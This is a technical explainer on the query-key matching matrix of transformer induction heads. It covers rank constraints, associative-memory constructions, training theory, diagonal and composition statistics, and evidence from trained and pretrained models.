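Each term stores one association, between a token's embedding and its remapped copy. If the embeddings are random vectors of length about 1, different ones are nearly perpendicular, so M is close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. In 128 dimensions, the size used in most of the paper's experiments, the dot product of two such vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.09, so the off-diagonal entries are small but not zero. Multiplying W_QK by a constant greater than 1 sharpens the attention. In our example, doubling the diagonal from 6 to 12 raises the attention weight on the matching token from 0.990 to 0.99998.

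The sum runs only over the tokens that the head has to match. In one of the paper's experiments, only two characters, "a" and "t", were followed by characters that changed from sequence to sequence, and the trained head attended mainly to what came after those two. When the choice of the two characters varied as well, the head responded to any repeated character. So the diagonal can be strong in some rows and absent in others, depending on which matches were useful in training.

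Training can also produce the hand-built pattern. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer, 32 tokens and 32 positions, and expressed its weights in terms of tokens and positions. The first layer's weights have a strong line just off the diagonal in the part that pairs positions with positions. The second layer's weights have a strong diagonal in the part that corresponds to M, which pairs current tokens with tokens the first head retrieved.

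They proved that, in a simplified version of the model, this part stays an exact multiple of the identity throughout training. The proof assumes that training starts from zero weights and that the data have no preferred direction, so no two tokens are more alike than any other two.

### Entries near the diagonal

Real vocabularies do not satisfy that assumption, because they often have separate tokens for the same word with and without a capital or a leading space. If we sort the vocabulary so that these variants are neighbours, the matrix for a head that treats them as related has small square blocks along the diagonal instead of single cells.

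Let a be the lower-case variant of A, and suppose that M[a, A] and M[A, a] are 4 while M[a, a] and M[A, A] are 6. In S A B C a, the final a has not occurred before, but B follows A, so it still scores 4 and gets 0.93 of the attention. In S A B a C a, C follows the exact match and gets 0.87, while B gets 0.12. If all four entries were 6, B and C would get equal attention. The four-entry combination from earlier measures the preference for the exact match over the variant. It is 12 for unrelated tokens, 4 for this pair, and 0 for a block with equal entries.

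Elhage and colleagues make a similar allowance when they test OV circuits for copying. One measure they suggest counts a token as copied if its own logit is among the few it raises most, even if a variant of the token ranks first. The same allowance makes sense for the rows of M.

However, some variants of a word have no row of their own because they split into several tokens. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. To predict after the split form what followed the whole word earlier, an induction head would need a large entry in row "alph" and column " Ralph". Sorting the tokens by spelling would not place that entry near the diagonal.

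In larger models the matching can be much looser. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found induction heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that match words across languages, opposites, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". One head, at the end of "gleam" in a poem, attended to the line break after "dream". The query carried the vowel sound at the end of the current line, and the key carried the same sound from just before the line break. The head then copied the line break, as a literal induction head would, so only the matching was looser.

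A large off-diagonal entry in M can be a useful near-match or the result of a column offset. The other entries in the column help distinguish the two. If M[aunt, uncle] is large and most other rows have ordinary values in column "uncle", the weights relate the two words. If nearly every row is high in that column, the head favours the token after "uncle", regardless of the current token.

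## How can a matrix of rank 64 pick out each of 50,000 tokens?

M is the product of the 50,000 × 64 factor L and the 64 × 50,000 factor R, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most 64. A diagonal matrix with a non-zero entry for every token, such as the identity, has rank 50,000, so M cannot have that form. If M were diagonal, it would have at most 64 non-zero entries, and the head could match only 64 tokens.

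For each current token a, the head only needs M[a, a] to exceed the other entries in row a by enough for the softmax to favour the right position. Two dimensions are enough to make M[a, a] the largest entry in its row. Place the 50,000 tokens at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and let M[a, b] be the dot product of points a and b. M then has rank 2, every diagonal entry is 1, and every other entry is smaller. But neighbours on the circle have a dot product of about 0.999999992, so the head would need scores in the billions to tell them apart. More dimensions allow a larger gap between the diagonal entry and the rest of its row.

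### Chance overlaps in 64 dimensions

Suppose the previous-token head's W_V turns each token's embedding into a code of 64 numbers, and the induction head's W_Q computes the same code from the current token. Suppose also that the induction head's W_K undoes the previous-token head's W_O, recovering the code from the residual stream. Then M[a, b] is the dot product of the codes of a and b.

If the codes are random 64-dimensional unit vectors, every diagonal entry is 1. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two different codes, which averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 1/8. In a row of 50,000 entries, the largest off-diagonal entry is typically about 0.5, or half the diagonal entry.

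No other choice of weights would make the overlaps smaller on average. The trace of a matrix is at most its Frobenius norm times the square root of its rank. A matrix with 50,000 ones on the diagonal has a trace of 50,000, so if its rank is 64, its squared entries must add up to at least 50,000²/64, or about 39 million. The diagonal supplies only 50,000 of that. The rest is spread over 2.5 billion off-diagonal entries, so their squares average at least about 1/64, which makes the root-mean-square overlap at least about 1/8. Training can still affect which tokens overlap, and an overlap between two tokens that never occur in the same text does no harm.

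The softmax compares only the positions in the current text, so the head only has to distinguish a token from the others in that text. Among 2,048 random codes, the largest chance overlap is about 0.4, while a matching code scores 1. That gap of about 0.6 gives the matching position only e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 times the attention of the next-highest position, but scaling up the weights widens the gap. The table shows how large the diagonal has to be, after all scaling, for a single matching position to get 0.99 of the attention.

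| Positions compared | Largest chance overlap (diagonal = 1) | Diagonal needed with no overlaps | Diagonal needed with random overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.3 |
| 2,048 | 0.4 | 12.2 | 13.6 |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 15.4 | 17.8 |

At the full context length, compressing the tokens to 64 dimensions raises the required diagonal from 12.2 to 13.6. A text that contained every token in the vocabulary would require a diagonal of only 17.8.

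Trained embeddings are harder to tell apart than random ones. Related tokens, such as the spelling variants in the previous section, tend to have similar embeddings, and they appear in the same texts more often than unrelated tokens. If two codes overlap by 0.9 and the diagonal is 13.6, the exact match scores 1.4 higher than the variant and gets only about four times as much attention. The codes may also vary much more in some directions than in others. If they effectively used only 16 dimensions, the standard deviation of the overlaps would be 1/4.

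Unequal code lengths can also make a token harder to pick out. A token whose code has length 0.5 has a diagonal entry of 0.25, while its largest chance overlap with 2,048 codes of length 1 is 0.2. But training adjusts the embeddings and both heads together, so it can separate the tokens that are most important to distinguish. The random estimate therefore shows that 64 dimensions can be enough, but it doesn't predict the entries of a trained M.

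### Storing pairs as outer products

*Birth of a Transformer* describes the matching as an associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors so that one vector in a pair retrieves the other. To store the pairs (u_k, v_k), we add up the outer products v_k u_k^T. Multiplying the sum by u_a gives Σ_k v_k (u_k · u_a), which is close to v_a if the u vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to each other.

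For an induction head, v_k is token k's embedding w_k, and u_k is the copy W_OV w_k that the previous-token head writes. This gives the construction from the previous section, W_QK = Σ_k w_k (W_OV w_k)^T. Substituting it into M gives

M[a, b] = w_a^T W_QK W_OV w_b = Σ_k (w_a · w_k) (W_OV w_k · W_OV w_b).

The first factor is about 1 when k = a, the second is about 1 when k = b, and each is near 0 otherwise. Both are large for the same k only if a = b, so M is nearly diagonal.

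This argument neglects the products of small factors, which is reasonable for a small vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, there are so many of these products that they outweigh the single large one, but they turn out to be harmless. For random embeddings of length 1, Σ_k w_k w_k^T is close to 50,000/768 ≈ 65 times the identity matrix. W_QK is therefore close to 65 W_OV^T, and

M[a, b] ≈ 65 (W_OV w_a) · (W_OV w_b).

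This is again the dot product of two codes, multiplied by 65. If W_OV compresses the embeddings to 64 dimensions without distorting them further, the overlaps are about 1/8 of the diagonal. So one linear map, the transpose of W_OV, matches every token with its own copy, and the head doesn't have to store 50,000 separate pairs.

Matching each token with an arbitrary partner would be harder than matching it with itself. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that if the input and output embeddings are independent random vectors of length 1, a d × d matrix of rank m can store N one-to-one associations when m × d exceeds N by a factor that grows as a power of log N. In our model m × d is 64 × 768 = 49,152, slightly below the vocabulary size, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that one head could store a random partner for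 every token. In the matrix they construct for the proof, a typical wrong entry would be about as large as the right one at this size. An induction head that matches tokens with themselves avoids this difficulty because the copy is a linear function of the embedding.

*Birth of a Transformer* mostly uses a full-size matrix in place of separate query and key weights. An appendix shows that the product of two thinner matrices can store the same pairs if the head dimension is large enough to keep the compressed vectors nearly perpendicular. The appendix gives no figure for the required dimension.

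### Does training find this matrix?

The paper's experiments use sequences of 256 characters from a vocabulary of 65. Most characters follow one another with the frequencies found in Shakespeare, but each sequence also has a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same output character always follows a given trigger. The outputs change from sequence to sequence, so the model can predict them reliably only by looking at what followed the trigger earlier in the sequence. An ordinary two-layer model with one head per layer got over 99% of these predictions right when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model got about 55%.

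To see what the weights learn, the paper simplifies the model. It freezes the embeddings and some of the value and output matrices at random values, and sets the query matrices to the identity, so the second head's key matrix serves as W_QK. In the simplest runs, training changes only both heads' key matrices and the second head's output matrix.

The memory-recall probe measures the fraction of the intended pairs that a matrix retrieves correctly. For the second head's key matrix, it scores the copy of each preceding token against the embedding of every possible current token, and counts a success if the preceding token's own embedding scores highest. This is the share of M's columns whose largest entry lies on the diagonal.

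The probe compares entries within a column, so it can't detect column offsets. In the five-token example, the extra 7 in column B misdirects the attention but would not change the recall.

The probes show that the second head's output matrix is learned first, then its key matrix (which does the matching), and then the first head's key matrix (which attends to the previous token). With the output matrix frozen for the first 300 steps, the two key matrices learned nothing during those steps. The output matrix could learn its associations while both attention patterns were still nearly uniform, although the model's predictions remained poor. The second head's key matrix was easier to learn with the first head's frozen than the first head's was with the second's frozen, but training them together seemed to help.

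The training signal can explain this order. With uniform attention, the second head copies an average of all the tokens so far. Because the right output is always among them, the output matrix can learn to raise the logit of whatever the head copies. Attending more to the right token then improves the prediction, so the matching weights also receive a training signal.

The matching can begin before a previous-token head has fully formed. An untrained first head averages over earlier tokens, so the position after a trigger already holds a weak copy of that trigger. A diagonal in M can therefore appear before the attention pattern that makes it useful.

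Training doesn't strengthen every diagonal entry equally. When the triggers varied, the matching matrix had weaker diagonal entries for some characters, apparently because capital letters were rarer and so served as triggers less often. Varying the triggers also slowed learning, which the paper attributes to the larger number of pairs the matching matrix has to store.

The recall probes behaved similarly in a fuller model with trained embeddings, layer normalisation and an MLP. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head accounted for most of the attention to the previous token, but several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour. In such a model, the M for one pair of heads may show only part of the matching. But none of these experiments tests the rank bound, because a vocabulary of 65 fits into 128 dimensions, so M can have full rank.

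### What theory says about gradient descent

*Birth of a Transformer* also proves that three gradient steps can produce the construction. The first step learns the output matrix, the second the matching matrix, and the third the previous-token matrix. The proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly distributed tokens, a single trigger per sequence and a dimension high enough to make the embeddings nearly perpendicular. It also counts the loss only at the trigger's second occurrence and restricts which parts of the residual stream the queries, keys and values can read.

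After the second step, up to a common factor, the diagonal entries of M are at least of order 1/T for sequences of length T, and the other entries are at most of order T/N for a vocabulary of N. The diagonal entries are therefore guaranteed to be clearly larger than the others only if N is much larger than T². At T = 256, N would have to be well above 65,536, but the experiments succeeded with a vocabulary of 65. This upper bound is deliberately crude, so the theorem is better at explaining the direction of learning than at predicting when learning will succeed.

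Muşat and colleagues derive the same order without prescribing it. Their sequences consist of n item–label pairs followed by one of the items, and the model has to give that item's label. They reduce the model to three numbers, the strengths of the output, matching and previous-token weights, and let all three change at once from zero. The output strength passes 1/2 first, after a time proportional to n. The matching strength passes 1/2 next and the previous-token strength last, both after times proportional to n².

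The proof requires all items, labels and positional vectors to be perpendicular to one another, and the queried item always belongs to the last pair. The restriction to three numbers seems mild, because the full simplified model, with 19 such numbers, trained in much the same way in experiments. The items are new random vectors in every sequence, so the model has no vocabulary to memorise. A multiple of the identity works because it matches any vector with itself.

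*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) reverses the order by design. Each sequence follows its own random rule for which token tends to come after which, which the model has to estimate from the text. Training first adjusts only the first layer, then only the matching weights, which start as a small multiple of the identity. A faint diagonal is therefore present from the start, and the theorem is that training strengthens it. Tokens are one-hot vectors, and the outputs of different layers occupy separate coordinates, so nothing overlaps. The sequence also has to be much longer than a bound that depends on the size of the alphabet.

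Under these assumptions, the gap between the diagonal entry and the other entries in its row grows as the logarithm of the sequence length, and the prediction error shrinks as a power of the length. In experiments with ten tokens, where all the weights were trainable, the matching block also converged to a multiple of the identity.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) extends the three-step analysis to models that encode relative rather than absolute position. In the previous-token half of the circuit, the learned association between neighbours weakens towards the end of the sequence with absolute positions but has the same strength everywhere with relative ones. A good diagonal in M may therefore be of little use late in a text if the first head no longer supplies the preceding token there.

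Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, study a single layer that has to output the previous token. When the training set reached about 300 sequences, the attention pattern that the data favoured most jumped from nearly uniform to a shift by one position. With linear attention instead of softmax, the shift developed gradually as the data increased. Their theory identifies the favoured pattern but doesn't describe how training reaches it. The transition also appeared when they trained the layer with Adam.

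The closest analysis of how many tokens can be handled in few dimensions is by Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*. They drop the assumptions of unlimited data and perpendicular embeddings. In their task, a one-layer model has to find one marked token in a sequence and output its label. After three gradient steps, its accuracy approaches 100% as the vocabulary grows, provided there are enough training examples and embedding dimensions for the vocabulary size and sequence length.

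With fewer dimensions, tokens overlap more, but the model can compensate with more data. For short sequences, it can learn with close to the minimum of both, but long sequences require more of one or the other. A lower bound shows that any method that learns only from gradients of the untrained model needs some of this extra data or dimension. Still, this task requires less of attention than induction does, because the same vector marks the right token in every sequence. The attention has to learn to recognise that one vector, whereas M has to match each current token with a different copy.

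## How is the strength of the diagonal measured, and what have trained models shown?

M is far too large to read entry by entry, so comparing many pairs of heads requires a single number for each pair. Researchers have used several such numbers, which can give conflicting results for the same matrix. In the table, the λ_i are the eigenvalues of M.

| Statistic | Definition | Typical value for random weights |
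|---|---|---|
| Share of matching rows | fraction of tokens a for which M[a, a] is the largest entry in row a | 1/50,000 |
| Row score | (M[a, a] − mean of row a) / (standard deviation of row a), averaged over all a | 0 |
| Trace | Σ_a M[a, a], which equals Σ_i λ_i | 0, give or take the scale of the weights |
| Eigenvalue ratio | Σ_i λ_i divided by the sum of the absolute values of the λ_i | 0 |

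### Counting rows and comparing spreads

The share of matching rows is the easiest measure to interpret. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) call it the token matching ratio in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*. The memory-recall probe in *Birth of a Transformer* is the same share taken over columns. The share doesn't measure how far the diagonal entry exceeds the others. For example, the 50,000 tokens on a circle in the previous section have a share of 1, although neighbours are almost impossible to tell apart. The share can also understate the strength of the diagonal for tokens that have close spelling variants.

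The row score takes the size of the lead into account, but only relative to the row's spread, while the softmax depends on the lead's absolute size. Multiplying M by 0.001 leaves every row score unchanged but makes the attention almost uniform. A higher score also doesn't always mean better matching. For the random 64-dimensional codes of the previous section, the row score is only about 8, yet a head with those codes can work well. In the five-token example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a clean diagonal of 6, the score for row A is about 224. Adding 7 to column B lowers it only to about 146, although the head now attends mostly to the wrong token.

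Song and colleagues use a related diagonal score. They take the 768 × 768 product W_QK W_OV, subtract the mean of all its entries from the mean of its diagonal, and divide by the standard deviation of all its entries. If the overall mean is near 0, the score is approximately the trace divided by the Frobenius norm, so it can't be much above √64 = 8 for heads of dimension 64. Independent random entries give values around 0.04.

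This version takes little compute, but it leaves out the embeddings, so it weights all directions equally, including those the token embeddings hardly use. This could matter because Elhage and colleagues found that the token embeddings of their wider models were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions.

### The trace and the eigenvalues

The trace of M is the average diagonal entry multiplied by the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, adding 1 to every entry of M raises the trace by 50,000 without changing the attention. Subtracting the mean of all entries from the mean of the diagonal avoids this problem. The result is half the average, over all pairs of tokens, of the four-entry combination defined earlier, so row and column offsets cancel.

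The trace also depends strongly on the scale of the weights. M is a product of six weight matrices, counting the embedding twice, so scaling each one by 1.1 multiplies the trace by 1.1^6, or about 1.77, but leaves the eigenvalue ratio unchanged.

An eigenvector v of M assigns a weight to every token and satisfies M v = λ v. Then v^T M v = λ v^T v, so if λ is a positive real number, the weighted set of tokens has a positive total score against itself. Such a set might be the different spellings of one word or, more broadly, all plural nouns. An eigenvector usually has entries of both signs, and it then describes two groups of tokens that match within each group and mismatch across groups. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the ratio is 1. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, so their imaginary parts cancel in the sum.

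Only 64 of the eigenvalues can be non-zero, and we can get them from a small matrix. Write M = L R as before. If L R v = λ v and λ is not 0, then multiplying both sides by R gives

R L (R v) = λ (R v),

so λ is also an eigenvalue of the 64 × 64 matrix R L, with eigenvector R v. The same argument works in reverse. The remaining 49,936 or more eigenvalues of M are 0 and add nothing to either sum in the ratio. For comparison, a 64 × 64 matrix of independent random entries typically has a ratio within a few hundredths of 0.

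A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee matching. If every entry of M is 20, the one non-zero eigenvalue is 1,000,000 and the ratio is 1, but the head has no preference among positions. Elhage and colleagues point out a less obvious problem, which is that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still have negative entries on its diagonal. Here is one for a vocabulary of two tokens:

| Current token | Preceding token A | Preceding token B |
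|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 6 |
| B | −1 | 4 |

The trace is 3 and the determinant is 2, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 2 and the ratio is 1. But the head scores the token after B higher whichever token is current, and by a wider margin when the current token is A. The four-entry combination is −2, whereas matching would make it positive.

This can happen because the eigenvectors, (3, 1) and (2, 1), are only about 8 degrees apart. In a symmetric matrix they would be perpendicular, and positive eigenvalues would then rule out negative diagonal entries. Elhage and colleagues describe positive eigenvalues of an OV circuit as evidence that the circuit copies on average. They use the ratio as a working measure because it agreed with their inspection of the weights.

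### How strongly two heads are connected

The composition score answers a different question. For K-composition, Elhage and colleagues define it as

‖W_QK W_OV‖_F / (‖W_QK‖_F ‖W_OV‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, W_OV belongs to the earlier head and W_QK to the later one. For Q-composition, W_QK is transposed, and for V-composition the later head's W_OV takes its place. They subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes, which for a 768-dimensional stream is about 1/√768, or 0.036. Most pairs of heads in their model scored well below this baseline.

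A high score means that the later head reads from directions the earlier head writes to, but we can't tell from it which tokens match. Reversing the sign of W_OV negates every entry of M, so a head that attended strongly to the token after an earlier copy would now attend weakly to it, yet the score would be the same. Rotating the directions that the induction head's query weights read from would also leave the score unchanged, while scrambling which current token goes with which preceding token.

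Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the score is also an unreliable measure of connection, because it gives the most weight to the directions in which the matrices are largest. Two heads that share all 64 directions with equal strength score 0.125 (1/√64), while two heads dominated by a single shared direction can score close to 1. The score also changes substantially when software folds layer normalisation and other constants into the weights.

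Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the size of the weights. It compares the 64-dimensional subspace that the earlier head's W_O writes to with the one that the later head's W_K reads from, by summing the squared cosines of the 64 principal angles between them. The result runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones, and two random subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream give about 5.3.

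Yamagiwa and colleagues compared both measures on a public two-layer attention-only model, using its top two previous-token heads and top two induction heads. The projection kernel was large for the top induction head paired with either previous-token head, and small for all other pairs. The composition score was large for only one of those two pairs and was also relatively high for many unrelated pairs.

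In GPT-2 small, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.84 across all pairs for K-composition, but −0.11 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. Selecting pairs that are high on at least one measure is enough to lower the correlation, so the second figure overstates the disagreement. The projection kernel was also high for links from previous-token heads to induction heads in this model, as well as for links from head L4H7, labeled an "Identity Head", to many later heads. Since the kernel for K-composition doesn't use W_Q or W_V, it can't distinguish a link that matches tokens with themselves from one that does something else.

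### The 2021 result and its correction

Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalue ratios of the K-composition term and the OV circuit for each second-layer head in their two-layer model, then plotted each head using the two ratios as coordinates. All the induction heads were in the corner where both ratios are strongly positive, as the proposed mechanism requires.

The researchers raise the objection that this might be circular, since they first singled out these heads for their unusually strong K-composition and then used the K-composition term to confirm what the heads do. They reply that a high composition score means the product is large, but doesn't make its eigenvalues positive. The score also has no bearing on the induction heads' own OV circuits, whose eigenvalues were positive too.

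The software error mentioned earlier affected the composition scores in the authors' diagram. To speed up calculations on low-rank matrices, their library moved a factor from one end of a product to the other, which changes the Frobenius norm. For K-composition, they meant to compute

‖W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V‖_F,

and the library instead computed one of

‖W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T‖_F or ‖W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O‖_F.

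Both mistaken versions contain the product W_V W_Q^T, which compares what the previous-token head reads with what the induction head's query reads. Suppose the previous-token head reads coordinate 1 and writes to coordinate 3, while the induction head's key reads coordinate 3 and its query reads coordinate 2. Under the intended norm, this is a full connection, but the mistaken norm is 0 because the query and the value read different coordinates. In induction, the query and the value should both read the current token's embedding, so the mistaken measure responded strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

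The original diagram showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, a previous-token head. The corrected diagram still shows that head's strong link to the induction heads, but also shows links that the mistake had hidden. The main one is between two of the induction heads and a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The model therefore has more than one source of composition, contrary to the original claim. The eigenvalue result is unaffected, because the library's shortcut is correct for eigenvalues.

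The correction somewhat strengthens the circularity objection. The authors had selected the heads using a quantity that is large when the query and the copied value read the same directions, which is much closer to self-matching than the score they intended. But this quantity is the same for a matrix and its negative, so the selection can't explain why the eigenvalues were positive. The result also comes from one small model with a handful of induction heads, and the authors chose that model because its pattern of composition looked simple.

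### Following the diagonal through training

Olsson and colleagues extended the measurement to attention-only models with up to six layers, saving 200 snapshots of each model during training. For every head after the first layer, they compared the trace of the weighted combination of matrices described earlier with a behavioural score, the head's average attention to the correct positions when 25 random tokens repeat four times. The two correlated well, so the weights alone give a good indication of which heads will attend to the correct positions.

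The trace also depends on the size of the weights. The trace curves bend noticeably at about 5 billion training tokens, well after the induction heads formed at 1 to 3 billion. The bend coincides with a scheduled reduction in weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. Olsson and colleagues regard the bend as unrelated to induction, and a change in the size of the weights is the likely cause. A rising trace is therefore not enough to show that a head's matching is improving.

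In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that induction heads appeared reliably in the two-layer attention-only models his group trained. He also reported that the previous-token head's OV matrix copied the token into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix mapped the copy back to the usual token embedding. This structure puts large values on the diagonal of M.

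Song and colleagues measured the diagonal while a model learned to copy. Their main model has two layers with one head each and no MLPs. Each training sequence has 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 64. A segment of 10 to 19 tokens appears twice in each sequence, surrounded by random filler. Token frequencies in the training data follow a power law. A second test set uses equally likely tokens and repeated segments of 25 tokens to check whether the model has learned a general copying rule.

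Around step 2,000, errors on both test sets fell sharply, while the diagonal score of W_QK W_OV and a measure of how well the two matrices' main directions align both jumped. The alignment measure is the largest cosine between two ten-dimensional subspaces. It is a weak test here because two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space already score roughly 0.7, but an average over all ten directions gave similar results.

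Song and colleagues showed the link between the diagonal and the copying rule more clearly in another experiment, which limited the number of different segments in the training data. With fewer than 740, the model failed to learn the general rule within 20,000 steps, though it could memorise the segments if there were few enough of them. With only 100 segments, the weight measurements didn't follow the pattern seen in the models that generalised. The diagonal was therefore associated with learning the rule, not just with low training error. As in *Birth of a Transformer*, however, the vocabulary was small enough for M to have full rank, so the experiment doesn't test how well the matching survives compression.

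### Pretrained language models

Song and colleagues then tested ten pretrained models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They ran each model on 100 prompts, each with 25 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and ranked the heads separately by their attention to the previous token and to the token that should come next. In GPT-2, pairs drawn from the top ten heads in each ranking had clearly higher diagonal scores than random pairs, and the other models gave consistent results. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the results show that the strong diagonal isn't confined to toy models.

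Further experiments used only heads that belonged to at least one pair with a diagonal score of 2.3 or more, up to ten heads of each kind. In GPT-2, where the maximum score is about 8, this threshold is far above chance but well short of perfect matching. The number of previous-token heads that passed ranged from one in Falcon-7B to ten in GPT-2.

A high score doesn't prove that one head feeds the other, because the calculation ignores the order of the layers. In Llama 3 8B, one of the selected previous-token heads is in layer 25, but all the selected induction heads are in layer 16 or earlier, so they cannot read its output.

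Song and colleagues propose that such matches arise because many heads share one low-dimensional subspace, which they call a bridge. They tested this by swapping the QK matrices among the selected induction heads. This changed the probability of the correct token only mildly, whereas substituting QK matrices from other, randomly chosen heads reduced it a lot.

They also estimated the shared subspace from the induction heads' QK matrices, using 50 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and about 5% of the dimensions in the other models. In the quarter of all heads with the highest induction scores, restricting the keys to this subspace reduced accuracy on repeated sequences only slightly, but removing the subspace from the keys reduced it greatly. These interventions are causal evidence that the shared directions matter for copying. They don't test the diagonal separately, since removing a subspace also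 removes any off-diagonal matches that pass through it.

### Matching nodes in a path-finding model

A token-to-token matrix can also show matching that none of the diagonal statistics would detect. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a six-layer transformer, with one head and one MLP per layer, trained to find paths in trees. Each input lists the edges of a 16-node binary tree in random order, followed by a goal and the root. The model must output the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the exact path for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

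The first-layer head copies each edge's source node to the position of its target node. It also copies the goal to the positions where the model outputs the path. The second-layer head, which Brinkmann and colleagues call a deduction head, then attends to the edge whose target is the goal and copies that edge's source, which is one step up the tree. Later layers repeat this step to move further up.

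To check the second-layer head, they computed a matrix that in our notation is

(W_OV W_E + MLP(W_OV W_E))^T W_QK W_E.

The second term in the brackets is the route through the first layer's MLP. It is an approximation, because the real MLP receives the copied token together with everything else at that position. By the definitions used here, the link is Q-composition, although the paper calls it K-composition. In the paper's mechanism, the copied goal is at the attending position, and the head compares it with target nodes at their own positions. The matrix is therefore the query-side counterpart of M.

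They considered the same calculation intractable for later layers, where heads interact through more MLPs, so they used an intervention called causal scrubbing instead. They replaced a head's output on one tree with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head only retrieves that node, the swap should not reduce the model's performance. The model kept close to 100% of its performance for paths of up to five edges.

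The vocabulary has only 35 tokens, so the second-layer matrix is small enough to inspect directly. Each node has two tokens, one for its role as a source and one for its role as a target. Brinkmann and colleagues display the part of the matrix that pairs source tokens with target tokens. A match there joins two different tokens for the same node, so it lies off the diagonal of the full matrix. If those were the only large entries, the trace and all the eigenvalues would be 0 even for a head that matches nodes perfectly. Reordering the columns so that each node's two tokens line up would put the matches on the diagonal.

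## Which other terms enter the attention score, and how is the direct path separated out?

M determines only one term of an induction head's attention score, and the softmax acts on the sum of all the terms. Taylor builds a toy induction head out of matching matrices and notes that M's term would dominate only if the weights also suppressed the others in the expansion. To check whether a trained model's weights do this, we have to list and measure the other terms.

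### The table of terms

GPT-2 and many other models add a position embedding to the token embedding before the first layer. A second-layer head then reads a sum of 14 parts at each position: the two embeddings and the outputs of twelve first-layer heads. (The 13 parts in the derivation of M left out position.) The attention score pairs every part on the query side with every part on the key side:

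s_ij = (1 / (8 σ_i σ_j)) Σ_u Σ_v u_i^T W_QK v_j,

where u and v each run over the 14 parts. This gives 14 × 14 = 196 terms, which we can lay out as a table with a row for each query part and a column for each key part. M belongs to the token-embedding row and the previous-token head's column.

One of the 196 terms is the direct path, with a token embedding on both sides. Twelve are K-composition terms, with the token embedding on the query side and a first-layer head on the key side. Another twelve are Q-composition terms, with the sides reversed, and 144 have a first-layer head on both sides. The next section covers the remaining 27, which involve the position embedding.

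These terms can draw attention to different positions. In the sequence S X A B C X A, for example, the last A is the query and B is the right position. Suppose that each term's matrix matches each token only with itself.

| Token on the query side | Token on the key side | Kind of term | Where the head would attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| current | source | direct path | both A's |
| current | one before the source | K-composition, governed by M | B |
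| current | two before the source | K-composition through another head | C |
| one before the current | source | Q-composition | both X's |
| one before the current | one before the source | both at once | both A's |
| one before the current | two before the source | both at once | B |

The term in the last row also identifies the right position, using information that M's term lacks. Elhage and colleagues report that some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends a bit further back than the previous token. They presume that its purpose is to create this term, which lets an induction head match more than one token of context.

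In the sequence S X A B Y A C X A, the first A comes after X and is followed by B, and the second comes after Y and is followed by C. With a diagonal of 6, M alone gives B and C 0.496 each of the final A's attention. If the term in the last row adds 2 wherever there is a match, B's score rises to 8 and its attention to 0.88, while C's attention falls to 0.12.

A first-layer head can also carry information about several earlier tokens. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, a post about a two-layer attention-only model, describes an induction head that combines with a head storing some kind of average over the previous four or five tokens. Together they can predict the next token in repeated sequences of two to five tokens. If the average were an even one over five tokens and the query came from the current token A alone, the K-composition term would add a fifth of A's diagonal entry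 to the score at each of the five positions after an earlier A. Another term would have to distinguish between those five positions.

Muşat and colleagues give a version of the table small enough to show in full. Their simplified model has one head per layer and stores what the first head retrieves in separate coordinates. Each side of the second head's score therefore has four parts (token, position, retrieved token and retrieved position), which makes 16 blocks. They proved that the eight blocks pairing a token with a position stay at zero throughout training, and that 12 numbers describe the rest. Of these 12, only the number that pairs the current token with the retrieved token grew large, while the number for the direct path stayed small.

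However, the direct path could contribute little in that task. Matching the queried item with its earlier copy directs attention to the item, but the model needs the label after it. The items are also new random vectors in every sequence, so the direct path can't learn a usual label for any of them. In ordinary text, a token often has a usual follower, so we can't assume that the direct path is small in a language model.

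### The direct-path term

The direct-path matrix is D = W_E^T W_QK W_E. Its rows are current tokens, as in M, but its columns are the source tokens themselves. A positive diagonal in D increases attention to earlier copies of the current token and to the current position, which always holds that token.

In the five-token example S A B C A, let M have 6 on its diagonal as before, and let D have d on its diagonal. The two A's now score d each, and B still scores 6.

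| Diagonal of D | Attention on B | Attention on each A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

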